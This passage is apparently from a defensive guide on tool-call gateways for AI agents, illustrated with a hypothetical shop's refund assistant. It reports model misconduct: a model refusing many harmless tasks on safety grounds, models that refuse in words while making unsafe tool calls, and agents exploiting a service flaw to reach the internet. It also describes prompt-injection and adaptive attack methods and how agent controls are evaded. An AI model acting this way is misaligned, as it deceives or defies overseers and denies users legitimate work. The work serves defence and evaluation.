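Uber's system checks sessions in two stages. A cheap model filters out clearly harmless sessions, and a stronger one examines the rest with access to company policies, the tools' source code and information on known attacks. In a benchmark drawn from Uber's experience, the system raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, while three other detectors each flagged 30 to 40 of them. But it caught only one of the five permission-abuse attacks, the category closest to privilege escalation.

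The table summarises the main tests. The figures marked "about" are derived from the published precision and recall.

| Detector and test | Abnormal cases | Found (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Liu and colleagues, clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 300 | 96.3 | about 3 |
| Liu and colleagues, purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 300 | 93.3 | about 6 |
| Advani, inserted steps | 836 | 91 | about 4 to 10 |
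| Advani, security benchmark RAS-Eval | 3,802 | 86 | No normal cases |
| Li and colleagues, Uber's benchmark | 42 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDojo | 38 | 100 | 5.5 |

Finding no false alarms in 260 tasks does not rule out a false-alarm rate of just over 1 percent, which would mean more than 100 false alerts in 10,000 sessions. Uber's system processes over 10,000 sessions a day. In live use, analysts judged 49 percent of its alerts false and 34 percent true. The other 17 percent were real detections without malicious intent, mostly from Uber's own security testers. The most frequent true alerts concerned exposed credentials, which are much more common at Uber than other attacks.

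These figures are weak evidence for a shop because none of the tests measured false alarms on live traffic from a customer-facing assistant, and most of the abnormal cases weren't escalations. The rates are also per run, task or session, so they can't directly replace the example's rate of 0.1 percent per call.

Uber also found that alerts about exposed credentials came too late, because the credentials had often already left the company. It added a fixed check that searches prompts for secrets and blocks them before they reach the agent. Of 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. A rule can often replace a detector that keeps finding the same describable fault.

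### From observing to enforcing

A new policy will also make mistakes. AWS's gateway has a `LOG_ONLY` mode that records the decision it would have made but doesn't block the call. The shop can run its policy this way for a few weeks and have employees compare the calls it would have refused with what the customers actually requested.

Employees who review the refusals might find that many concern gifts. For example, someone who received a lamp asks when the replacement will arrive, but the order belongs to the friend who bought it. The shop could add a rule that lets a verified recipient see only the delivery status. Employees should also check a sample of the calls that the policy would permit, because if they review only refusals, they will find only the rules that are too strict.

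During observation, the gateway blocks nothing, so improper calls still take effect and the shop doesn't learn how the assistant reacts to a refusal. Existing controls, such as the payment system's approval rule, must therefore stay on. The trial should also include some backend failures. To test a revised policy later, the shop can't replay old calls if it stored their arguments only as digests, so the gateway should evaluate the old and new policies side by side on live calls.

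The shop can then enforce the policy in order of risk. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) raises an action's risk by one level if the action affects more than ten entities or can't be undone, and lowers it by one level if the action affects only one. By this measure, the shop would start with bulk actions, refunds and outside email. It should enforce the ownership check on orders just as early, because it can't take back a stranger's address once a customer has read it. Rules that depend on a model's judgement can stay in observation longer.

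AWS advises a review every quarter to remove unused permissions. The log helps here too, because it shows which tools the assistant hasn't called.

### From a refusal to a suspension

The response should match both the strength of the evidence and the possible harm:

| Response | When to use it | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | It breaks a fixed rule | The conversation continues |
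| Require approval | The rules permit it, but a detector finds it suspicious | One customer waits |
| Restrict the agent to reading | Several suspicious calls occur in one task | It can answer questions but not act |
| Revoke the token | Someone may be misusing the credential | The current request ends |
| Suspend the agent | The problem affects many conversations | Employees take over |

Requiring approval works well when an alert is doubtful because a mistake only causes a delay, provided the approval covers only that exact request. *SoK* also recommends limiting the agent to simulated actions as a step before suspension.

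Revoking a token may not work immediately. A backend that checks only the signature and expiry will accept the token until it expires, which is one reason to issue tokens that last only two minutes. The gateway can refuse the token at once, but only for calls that pass through it. It should also cancel any held requests from the same task. Surapani and colleagues describe revoking authority that has already reached other agents, cached data and pending calls as one of the unsolved problems.

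Suspending the assistant stops every customer's conversation, so an attacker could try to force a suspension by planting instructions that trigger alerts. The shop should first isolate the affected conversation and let a person decide whether to suspend the assistant, unless the gateway finds clear rule violations across many accounts. Before restarting the assistant, employees should save the logs, replace any exposed credentials and remove the text that caused the problem.

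### What a refusal should tell the agent

To keep the assistant from trying yet another tool after the refused `admin_refund`, the gateway could return:

```
{"status": "refused",
 "reason": "admin_refund is not permitted for this task",
 "retry": false,
 "next_step": "Try issue_refund again in 60 seconds,
               or tell the customer to wait"}
```

An explanation given with a denial distinguishes a refusal, which another attempt won't change, from an outage, which may soon end, and names the safe next step. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested such explanations with five models. Compared with a bare denial, they reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that the agent later completed properly, for example by first obtaining a confirmation, rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. Overall task success rose only from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

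*MetaPermit* (2026) compared three kinds of refusal in 70 cases that contained attacks, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7:

| Refusal | User's task completed (%) | Completed after a refusal (%) | Attacks succeeded (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explains the failed condition | 60.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Says only that the call was denied | 52.9 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| Gives no message | 50.0 | 34.9 | 2.9 |

The sample is small, so 2.9 percent is only two attacks. But the explanations didn't help the attackers, because the policy stayed the same whatever the agent tried next. The gateway must likewise keep refusing `admin_refund` even if the assistant ignores the message.

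The gateway should leave some details out of the explanation, since the assistant may repeat it to an attacker. For example, when a detector flags a request, the gateway shouldn't reveal which signal triggered the detector. It only needs to report that an employee has to review the request.

Developers also have to decide what the agent does after the gateway blocks a call. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, can instruct an agent to ask the user for permission, to find a way around the blocked resource, or to retry until the system grants the permission automatically. The paper recommends one of the first two, with a person setting the permissions. In the shop, a request for a larger refund has to go to an employee, because the customer can't approve her own. The assistant should give her a reference number for the refused request, so an employee can find the record and correct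 the decision if the gateway was wrong.

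## Testing whether the gateway blocks escalation

Before the shop relies on its gateway, it should test whether the gateway blocks improper requests and lets proper ones through. The tests need copies of the order database, the payment system and the mail server, with at least two invented customers. Testers can put a unique marker string in each protected field, then search the gateway's responses for those strings. Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark uses such markers, along with destination addresses that can't receive anything.

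### Seven tests and their pass conditions

| Test | Example in the shop | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | A customer asks for 20 euros back on the broken lamp | The payment system records one refund of 20 euros on order 1042 |
| Single forbidden call | `get_order` for order 2077, or a 300-euro refund without approval | No marker from order 2077 leaves the gateway, and no refund appears |
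| Forbidden chain | The assistant reads order 1042, then emails a summary to a stranger | The mail server sends nothing to that address |
| Missing identity | A call without a token, or with a token that omits the customer or the agent | No backend receives the request |
| Policy failure | The policy engine stops, or the approval records are unavailable | No refund appears, and no protected data leaves the gateway |
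| Direct route | A program on the assistant's machine contacts the payment system with an old credential | The payment system rejects the request |
| Adaptive attacker | An attacker reads each refusal and tries again | No forbidden effect or marker appears after any attempt |

These conditions do not depend on what the assistant writes, because a model can refuse in words and still act. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models matched versions of the same harmful requests, with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in plain chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. All five are open models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may have different rates. A model's text and tool calls can also conflict within one turn. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a model that replied that it had to follow data protection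 protocols while calling tools to query clinical data and export a document. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports refusals that came after the model had issued the call.

Testers should compare the backends' records before and after each test. They should judge the changes with rules written separately from the gateway's policy, because otherwise a mistake in the policy will both allow a violation and hide it from the test. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, measures violations with separate handwritten rules, 16 for an airline and 11 for a shop.

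A forbidden call can fail for reasons unrelated to the gateway. If order 2077 doesn't exist in the test database, the test will pass even without a gateway. Testers should first send each forbidden call with the gateway's rules switched off and confirm that the call succeeds.

Testers need both handwritten calls and full conversations. With handwritten calls, they can check what the gateway does with a bad request even if the current model would never make one. Full conversations show whether the assistant can still do its work, and may produce requests the testers didn't think of.

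For the identity test, testers should remove the customer's identity and the agent's identity separately, because a missing agent identity could lift the limits that apply only to that agent. The gateway that Millstone and colleagues describe refuses requests when the policy fails to load or a rule can't be evaluated, and the shop should cause both failures on purpose. The gateway in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) instead records the error and allows the original call, so a bug in a check doesn't block legitimate work. That gateway would fail the shop's test if the broken check were the one for refund approvals.

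For direct routes, testers have to check the payment system's log, because a request that bypasses the gateway never appears in the gateway's log.

### Attackers who adapt to refusals

A fixed list of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that improves its planted text over six rounds. In each round, a language model reviews the best attempts so far, suggests why the others failed and writes a new one. Its only feedback is how often each attempt succeeded. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for planted instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but the improved attacks succeeded 28.0 percent of the time.

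Progent is more like a gateway than PIGuard is, because it checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments, while PIGuard examines text. The improved attacks succeeded against Progent 7.7 percent of the time with the same model.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, also tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, averaged over three runs. The researchers then disguised the harmful action as a routine, authorized step so that the model that updates Progent's rules would allow it. This attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. They suggest that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the lower figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

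The shop's adaptive attacker should know the policy and receive the same refusal messages that the live gateway returns. A success rate also means little without the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which attack success rose from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred, though those attacks targeted the model rather than a gateway.

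The test's result also depends on how specific the customers' requests are. Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked best when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do all the tasks on my list". Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 percent of such cases and in at most 63.9 percent of cases where the user named the action. A test containing only specific requests would miss the shop's riskiest conversations, such as a customer asking the assistant to do whatever her ticket says.

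### Attack success, false refusal, task completion and delay

The shop needs four measures to judge the results:

- **Attack success** is the share of attacks that cause a forbidden backend effect or expose protected data.
- **False refusal** is the share of permitted calls that the gateway refuses or unnecessarily holds.
- **Task completion** is the share of legitimate tasks that end with the correct result, measured separately with and without attacks.
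- **Added delay** is the time a task takes with the gateway minus the time it takes without.

Published attack success rates don't always define success the same way. Mellafe Zuvic counts an attack on a model as successful when the model attempts an unauthorized call, even though the test environment blocks any real effect. A gateway could therefore block every such call without changing the success rate.

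Attack success alone would favour a gateway that refuses everything. The following figures are invented, in percent:

| Gateway | Attack success | False refusal | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Refuses every call | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Blocks most attacks and little else | 1 | 2 | 87 |

A gateway that refuses every call scores best at stopping attacks and adds almost no delay, but the assistant can complete only the few tasks that need no tools. Real defences can have the same problem to a lesser degree. In Narisetty and colleagues' workplace-chat tests, Progent cut attack success from 58.3 to 10.8 percent, but task completion under attack also fell, from 47.5 to 20.8 percent.

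A model that rarely acts can make the whole system look safe in the same way. Command R, one of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, made unsafe calls on only 11 percent of harmful requests, but those were the only harmful requests on which it called a tool at all. It also called tools on just 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. A gateway can also look effective because the model itself resists the attack. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence would have scored near zero. The shop should always report results both with and without the gateway.

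*NOMOS* measures violations as a share of the calls that reached the backend, which leaves out refused calls. Suppose an agent attempts 80 permitted refunds and 20 forbidden ones, and a gateway refuses 75 of the permitted refunds and 15 of the forbidden ones. Half of the ten refunds that get through are forbidden, even though the gateway blocked three quarters of the forbidden attempts. Counting violations per attempted attack and false refusals per permitted call measures the two faults separately.

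Delay should be measured over the whole task, including retries after a refusal, because timing only the gateway's check can miss most of the delay. Progent's model-written rules required about 15 times as many model calls per task in Narisetty and colleagues' tests. Fixed code can decide very quickly. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gateway that issues a short-lived token for each approved call, and every check timed in the paper took less than 0.2 milliseconds. The shop should report the slowest 1 percent of tasks as well as the median, and count time spent waiting for an employee separately.

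### What zero failures prove

In three tests, ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's checker for single calls, blocked all 48 handwritten forbidden calls and all 29 unauthorized attempts by an adaptive attacker, and allowed all 10 permitted calls. With so few trials, the true failure rates could still be well above zero.

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

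(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

| Test | Failures | Calculation | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Handwritten forbidden calls | 0 of 48 | 1 − 0.05<sup>1/48</sup> | about 6% |
| Adaptive attacker | 0 of 29 | 1 − 0.05<sup>1/29</sup> | about 10% |
| Permitted calls | 0 of 10 | 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> | about 26% |

If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 percent. The last result therefore can't rule out that the gateway wrongly refuses a quarter of permitted calls. To bring the bound below 1 percent, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure. The shop can easily collect that many permitted calls while its policy is in observe-only mode.

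The 6 percent bound is less reliable than the formula suggests, because Mellafe Zuvic wrote the 48 calls himself instead of sampling them from real attacks. They include changes of case, invisible characters, wrong data types and unusual amounts. The same suite exposed the earlier NaN fault, which he then fixed, so ScopeGate had been changed to pass at least one of the cases. Repeating the 48 calls wouldn't add evidence, since the same code makes the same decision on each call every time.

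Independence is even harder to assume when trials are adaptive. In this test, a GLM-5.2 model made attempts over 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal. Nine attempts were malformed and two were harmless, which leaves the 29 unauthorized ones. Because the model could use earlier refusals to choose its next attempt, it may have tried small variations on one failed idea, so the 29 attempts may provide much less information than 29 independent attacks. It may also have been getting closer to a bypass, in which case ScopeGate's chance of failure was rising and no single *p* describes it.

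A better design restarts the attacker many times, with different models and starting ideas, and counts each complete run as one trial. Counted this way, the 40 rounds are a single trial, and the upper bound is 95 percent. One adaptive run therefore provides little evidence about other attackers, though the high bound doesn't mean ScopeGate is likely to fail.

### How a high blocking rate can hide an open path

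In an organization with many tools, a mistake in one manifest can expose data even if all the others are correct. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, studied this problem in tool catalogs, the sets of tools available to an agent. A manifest's source policy limits where data from a confidential source can go. If the policy wrongly allows that data to go to any web address, ChainCaps enforces the policy as written.

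Suppose a catalog has *M* independently written source policies, and each is wrong with probability *p*. One policy is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them are correct with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>. The chance of at least one open path is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>

The share of attacks blocked stays at about 1 − *p* however large the catalog is, because each attack tests one source.

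Karunanithi checked this by generating 2,000 catalogs for each size and error rate. About 30 percent of the tools in each catalog were confidential sources whose data the agent could display but not send out. The test read every confidential source, passed its data through up to two tools that transformed it, and tried to send the result to an attacker's web address. A catalog counted as vulnerable if ChainCaps accepted at least one of these paths. At an error rate of 8 percent, the results were:

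| Tools | Confidential sources | Attacks blocked (%) | Vulnerable catalogs (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3 | 92.0 | 21.8 |
| 25 | 7 | 92.1 | 44.8 |
| 50 | 15 | 92.1 | 71.0 |
| 100 | 30 | 91.9 | 91.2 |
| 200 | 60 | 92.0 | 99.4 |

With correct manifests, ChainCaps blocked every attack at every size. A second system, OpenAPPA, made the same decision as ChainCaps on all 488,400 paths that Karunanithi tested on both. He concludes that combining tools gives no protection against a wrong source policy. But the test made that outcome likely, because the transforming tools added no limits of their own. A tool with a stricter manifest could block some of the paths.

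The formula also gives the error rate that a catalog can tolerate. To keep the chance of an open path at or below a target *ε*, each policy may be wrong with a probability of at most:

*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>1/*M*</sup> ≈ *ε*/*M*

For a 5 percent target and 60 independent policies, this is about 0.086 percent, or fewer than one error in a thousand policies.

### Errors that cluster by author

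Mistakes in real policies are rarely independent. Somebody who misunderstands a rule about customer data will probably make the same mistake for every tool that reads it, while a careful author may make no mistakes. Karunanithi measured this by having twelve small local models and three current Anthropic models write manifests for 28 tools, 19 of which were sensitive sources. Each model described one tool at a time, so it couldn't copy its earlier answers.

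Even when the prompt included the organization's exact policy, each model gave too much permission to between 0 and 17 sources. The counts varied 9.2 times as much as they would have if the errors had been independent. The three Anthropic models gave no source too much permission, while several of the small models gave too much to most sources.

To account for this, Karunanithi gave each catalog's author a personal error rate *π*, which varies between authors but averages *p*. For *S* confidential sources, the chance of an open path becomes:

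1 − E[(1 − *π*)<sup>*S*</sup>]

E is the average over authors. At an average error rate of 8 percent, 35.0 percent of 200-tool catalogs were vulnerable under this model, instead of 99.4 percent. The 60 policies carried the same risk as about five independent ones (95 percent interval, 3.4 to 9.2). This estimate assumes errors cluster as strongly at 8 percent as they did in the authoring test, where error rates were much higher.

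Clustering makes a catalog less likely to have any open paths, but vulnerable catalogs then have more of them, an average of 13.7 instead of 4.8. The gateway blocks about 92 percent of attacks in both cases, so the block rate can't be used to tell whether there is clustering.

Karunanithi then used 114 real tools from the MCP servers of GitHub, PostHog, LaunchDarkly and Sentry. OpenAPPA's developers had written rules for these tools, which served as the correct answers, and 93 of the tools returned restricted data. The same fifteen models wrote manifests from the tools' descriptions:

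| Information given to the models | Attacks blocked (%) | Catalogs with an open path | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Descriptions only | 88.7 | 9 of 15 | almost 15 of 15 |
| Descriptions and policy | 87.5 | 6 of 15 | almost 15 of 15 |

Each catalog is one model's set of manifests for all four services. With the policy, two small models made 155 of the 175 errors that opened a path to the web. But one Anthropic model's single error left its catalog open, although its manifests blocked 92 of 93 attacks. The statistical model that gave each AI model its own error rate predicted about 9 and 5 open catalogs. It had been fitted to the same answers, so this shows that it can describe the pattern but doesn't show that it could predict another group's errors.

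Finding that a catalog is vulnerable shows that the system would accept an escalation path. It doesn't show how often an agent would try that path, whether an attacker could find it, or whether another control would stop the request. The 99.4 percent figure is therefore not the probability that attackers would compromise a company with 200 tools.

The test also has to cover every kind of sink. In one version, Karunanithi spread the errors over web requests, email and files in the proportions the fifteen models produced without the policy. A test of web requests alone found 30.2 percent of 200-tool catalogs vulnerable, while a test of all three found 99.4 percent. The shop has few enough tools to test every confidential source with every sink, including the chat reply and database fields that outsiders can read. It should treat any open path as a failure, whatever the average blocking rate.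 It should also have a second person check any manifest written by one person or model.

### When to test again

Testers should test each new tool in combination with existing ones as well as by itself. They should combine a tool that reads confidential data with every existing sink, and a tool that can send data out with every existing source. In the shop, connecting a text-message service would create another way to send out orders, tickets and customer records.

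A schema change can also create a gap, even if the policy stays the same. Some attacks that got past Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's gateway used arguments that the policy didn't check, and others used values from result fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted. If the shop adds a free-text `reason` field to its orders or a `payout_account` argument to refunds, it should test the new field or argument before the assistant can use it.

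A new model can change the results even when the policy stays the same. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested attacks on the AgentDojo tasks under one frozen policy, and 5.09 percent succeeded with GPT-4o and none with GPT-5.4. Switching to a cheaper model could raise the success rate. In Mellafe Zuvic's comparison of 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted an unauthorized call in 60.3 percent of attacks on average, compared with 18.9 percent for the flagship models. The full conversations therefore need repeating whenever the model changes, while the handwritten calls need repeating only if a model contributes to the gateway's decisions.

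After a policy change, testers should repeat the permitted work as well as the attacks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's analysis program found a customer-service policy under which nobody could ever use `delete_customer`, because one rule required another permission alongside it and a second rule forbade that combination. Testers should run the same tests after updates to the gateway's software, since an update can change how the gateway handles errors or oversized requests. The shop should also keep some tests hidden from the people who write the rules. After they adjust a rule to pass a test, that test can still catch the old fault if it returns, but it no longer measures how the gateway handles an unfamiliar request.

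## What a gateway cannot see

A gateway that passes every test can still miss an escalation, because it can inspect only the requests and responses that go through it. It has no access to what the customer intended or what a backend does with a request. Stricter rules don't supply this information, so each gap needs a control outside the gateway.

### Valid requests with the wrong purpose

Suppose a customer whose lamp arrived broken writes "please sort out order 1042". She wants a new lamp, but the assistant refunds her 20 euros. The order is hers, the claim is unpaid and the amount is below the limit, so the shop's policy permits the call. Checking the call against her request wouldn't catch the mistake either, because a refund is a reasonable reading of "sort out".

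A valid token doesn't show that the user delegated a particular action, as Surapani and colleagues point out. Millstone and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise the issues in one engineering project but holds a credential for several, so the backend accepts reads from all of them. A gateway can restrict the agent to the right project if the user named it, but it can't infer a limit the user never stated.

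Only the customer knows what she wanted, so the shop can ask her to confirm the refund outside the chat before paying it. If it asks about every small action, she will probably stop reading the questions. The shop should ask only about actions that are hard to undo, and use credentials with narrow permissions to limit the damage from other actions.

### Influence that leaves no trace in the request

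Suppose order 1042 contains an employee's private note that the customer may be committing fraud. The assistant reads the note, then books a replacement delivery and asks the courier to collect a signature. A filter that searches the booking for the note's wording finds nothing, but the courier may still guess why the shop wants a signature.

Jiang and colleagues do not claim that ChainCaps controls such influence through the model's hidden state. ChainCaps's conservative context tracking covers part of the gap by restricting everything the model writes after reading the note. But this works only if the proxy detected the note entering the context. If the application's own code had copied the note into the prompt, the proxy would have no record of it.

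The assistant's reply to the customer also bypasses the tool gateway, because it isn't a tool call. The shop could filter replies separately, but a filter can't catch every paraphrase of the note, and the model can sometimes reconstruct a value it never received. The safest control is still to remove the note before the model receives it, as OBPE does.

Even a system that tracks every value can miss an influence. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, discuss a fault that other researchers found in CaMeL, which runs an agent's plan as a program. Adapted to the shop, the fault looks like this:

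```
signature = False
if note_mentions_fraud:
    signature = True
```

If the note mentions fraud, the last line runs, and CaMeL can record that `signature` depends on the note. Otherwise, the line never runs and `signature` keeps its original label, even though anyone who learns that its value is `False` also learns that the note doesn't mention fraud.

### Code that the agent runs

If the shop gives its assistant a tool for running scripts, perhaps to prepare a spreadsheet of refunds, the gateway receives a single call containing the script, not a separate request for each file the script opens or connection it makes. Scanning the script before it runs may catch an obvious leak, but the script can assemble a web address or download more code while running.

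Excluding Qwen 3.5, attacks against ChainCaps succeeded on average 5 percent of the time through such scripts and 8 percent of the time through a command shell. Jiang and colleagues suggest inspecting such programs at the operating system level or monitoring the network they use.

It is simpler for the shop to isolate each script in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and networks. The script gets the refund data it needs but no credentials or network connection, so nobody has to predict what it will do. The spreadsheet it produces can still contain private data, so it needs the same restrictions as the original records.

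A gateway that checks only tool calls can also miss some MCP messages. Millstone and colleagues' prototype doesn't cover streamed answers or MCP's requests for resources and prompts, which need separate checks. A company that uses these features has to add those checks or turn the features off.

### Tools that do more than they declare

A manifest for `track_parcel` might declare that the tool takes an address and returns a delivery status. The server behind it could also keep a copy of every address, and the gateway would still record an ordinary call and response.

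Jiang and colleagues' program checks manifests for accidental mistakes, not deliberate deception. They call for a review of the tool, a sandbox or isolation at a lower level when a server may be malicious. Reviewing tools in bulk would be difficult. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

The shop needs only a few tools, so it can review the servers it runs and allow each one to connect only to the services it needs. It should also pin each server's version, because an update could change the server's behaviour after the review. It can't inspect a server that the courier runs, so the best protection there is to send less data, such as a parcel number instead of the customer's address.

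### Flaws in permitted services

A service can also grant more access than its owners intended, even if they wrote its manifest honestly. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, agents exploited a vulnerability in a service OpenAI had given them and reached the internet, which the controls should have prevented.

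In the shop, a flaw in the order service might let a permitted request change records that the assistant may only read. The gateway would have applied its rule correctly, and it couldn't undo a change made inside the service. The shop couldn't rely on the faulty service to check itself, so the protection has to come from the systems behind it. If the payment system requires approval for large refunds even when the order service requests them, a flaw in the order service alone won't be enough to get a large refund. The order service's own database account should also have only the permissions its job requires.

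Backend authorization therefore remains useful behind a gateway, because it doesn't depend on the gateway having understood the full effect of a request.

### Designing the agent so that data can't choose actions

The main alternative to judging an agent's requests is to restrict how it chooses them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the model that plans from a model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. If a customer asks the assistant to email her receipt to the address in her ticket, CaMeL's planning model might write:

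```
ticket  = get_ticket(order="1042")
address = reader("Find the email address", ticket)
receipt = get_receipt(order="1042")
send_email(to=address, body=receipt)
```

The planning model writes this program from her request and the tool descriptions, before anyone opens the ticket. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program and makes the calls. If the ticket contains an instruction to refund 300 euros, the interpreter doesn't issue the refund, because the program has no refund step.

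The fixed program protects the choice of tools, but the ticket can still supply an attacker's address, just as Ji and colleagues got an attacker's ID into a correctly planned call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that, to stop this, CaMeL attaches information about permitted uses to every value and checks it against written policies at each tool call. The safety of the arguments therefore depends on the policies. For example, the shop could write a policy that `send_email` accepts only addresses from its customer database.

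*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that labels all the data while a planner chooses one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another can record who may read it. A value made from trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. As with ChainCaps's budgets, a value made from several inputs keeps only the permissions they share, so only people who may read every input may read the result.

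Fides stores an untrusted result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a second model extract an answer in a fixed format. If the planner reads the full contents itself, the whole context counts as untrusted, which limits what the agent may do next.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set out two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. The first allows an action with consequences only in a trusted context. The second allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it or the decision to send it came from a trusted context. Under the first policy, the assistant couldn't read a ticket in full and then issue a refund on its own authority.

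Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo when given suitable policies, but practical attacks succeeded against all the planners tested, including Fides, when there were no policy checks. CaMeL and Fides also depend on the tools being trustworthy, so neither would protect the shop from an untrustworthy `track_parcel` server.

### The cost in completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from such defences at up to 30 percent of completed tasks on AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL on newer models with two sets of harmless tasks. AssetOpsBench concerns industrial equipment, and 112 of its tasks were usable. MultiAgentDojo divides AgentDojo's 97 tasks among several agents. In each case, a central agent delegated work to specialised ones, and each ran CaMeL separately. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

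| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 13.4 |

CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench and 23.5 on MultiAgentDojo. The losses do not consistently shrink as models improve, although Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that stronger models lose less. On AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 lost 5.4 points, while Fable 5 lost 21.4, more than the older GPT-4.1. Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo results are hard to interpret because it refused many harmless tasks on safety grounds. On the 45 tasks without refusals, CaMeL reduced its completion rate from 91.1 to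 84.4 percent.

Most failures arose because the planner had to commit to a plan before it had any data. The planner can write a branch for a refund that depends on whether a parcel is late, because it can foresee both outcomes, but it can't plan the steps for a request to do whatever a ticket says before the ticket has been read. An agent can also continue with the wrong data. In several AssetOpsBench runs, one agent couldn't find the exact equipment or dates requested and returned something close, and the agent above it proceeded as if the answer were correct.

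These runs used CaMeL without data policies. Adding them would probably cause more tasks to fail, because some legitimate calls would violate a policy.

The security benefit also depended on the model. On MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL cut attack success from 36.1 to 0.5 percent with GPT-4.1. With GPT-5.5, none of the 949 attacks succeeded even without CaMeL, so it had no measurable benefit, and it lowered the completion rate by 13.4 points. CaMeL might still protect such models, since the benchmark may not contain the attacks that would work on them.

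A second test, reported in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), also found that CaMeL gave strong protection but completed few tasks. Newly written attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time without a defence and 2.5 percent with CaMeL, which completed 27.5 percent of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, let 7.5 percent of attacks through but completed 90 percent of tasks. A company that could tolerate an occasional successful attack might reasonably prefer PromptArmor, but the choice is harder for a payment system, where one successful attack could be expensive.

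### Counting human approvals as part of the cost

Kolluri and colleagues object that these comparisons treat the unprotected agent too generously. In practice, companies often make such an agent ask a person before every action with consequences. An agent with fixed policies needs to ask only when an action would break one. They therefore measure the share of *n* tasks that an agent completes with no more than *k* approvals each:

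TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) / *n*

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without human approval. Earlier studies compared this figure for protected agents with the completion rate of unprotected agents that could act freely, which is equivalent to giving them unlimited approvals. Kolluri and colleagues report that a basic labeling system reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 on AgentDojo without lowering task completion.

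Their own design, Prudentia, adds to Fides a planner that knows the policies. It completed up to 9 percent more tasks than Fides without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Part of the difference comes from a new kind of approval. If a user asks the agent to carry out ten tasks from an email, she can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if she overlooks a planted instruction in the email, her approval makes that instruction trusted too.

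The restrictions also require more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that on 17 desktop tasks, agents used 1.8 million input tokens without a defence, 3.0 million with CaMeL and 51.7 million with Fides. The defended agents had five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase.

### When protected agents exchange messages

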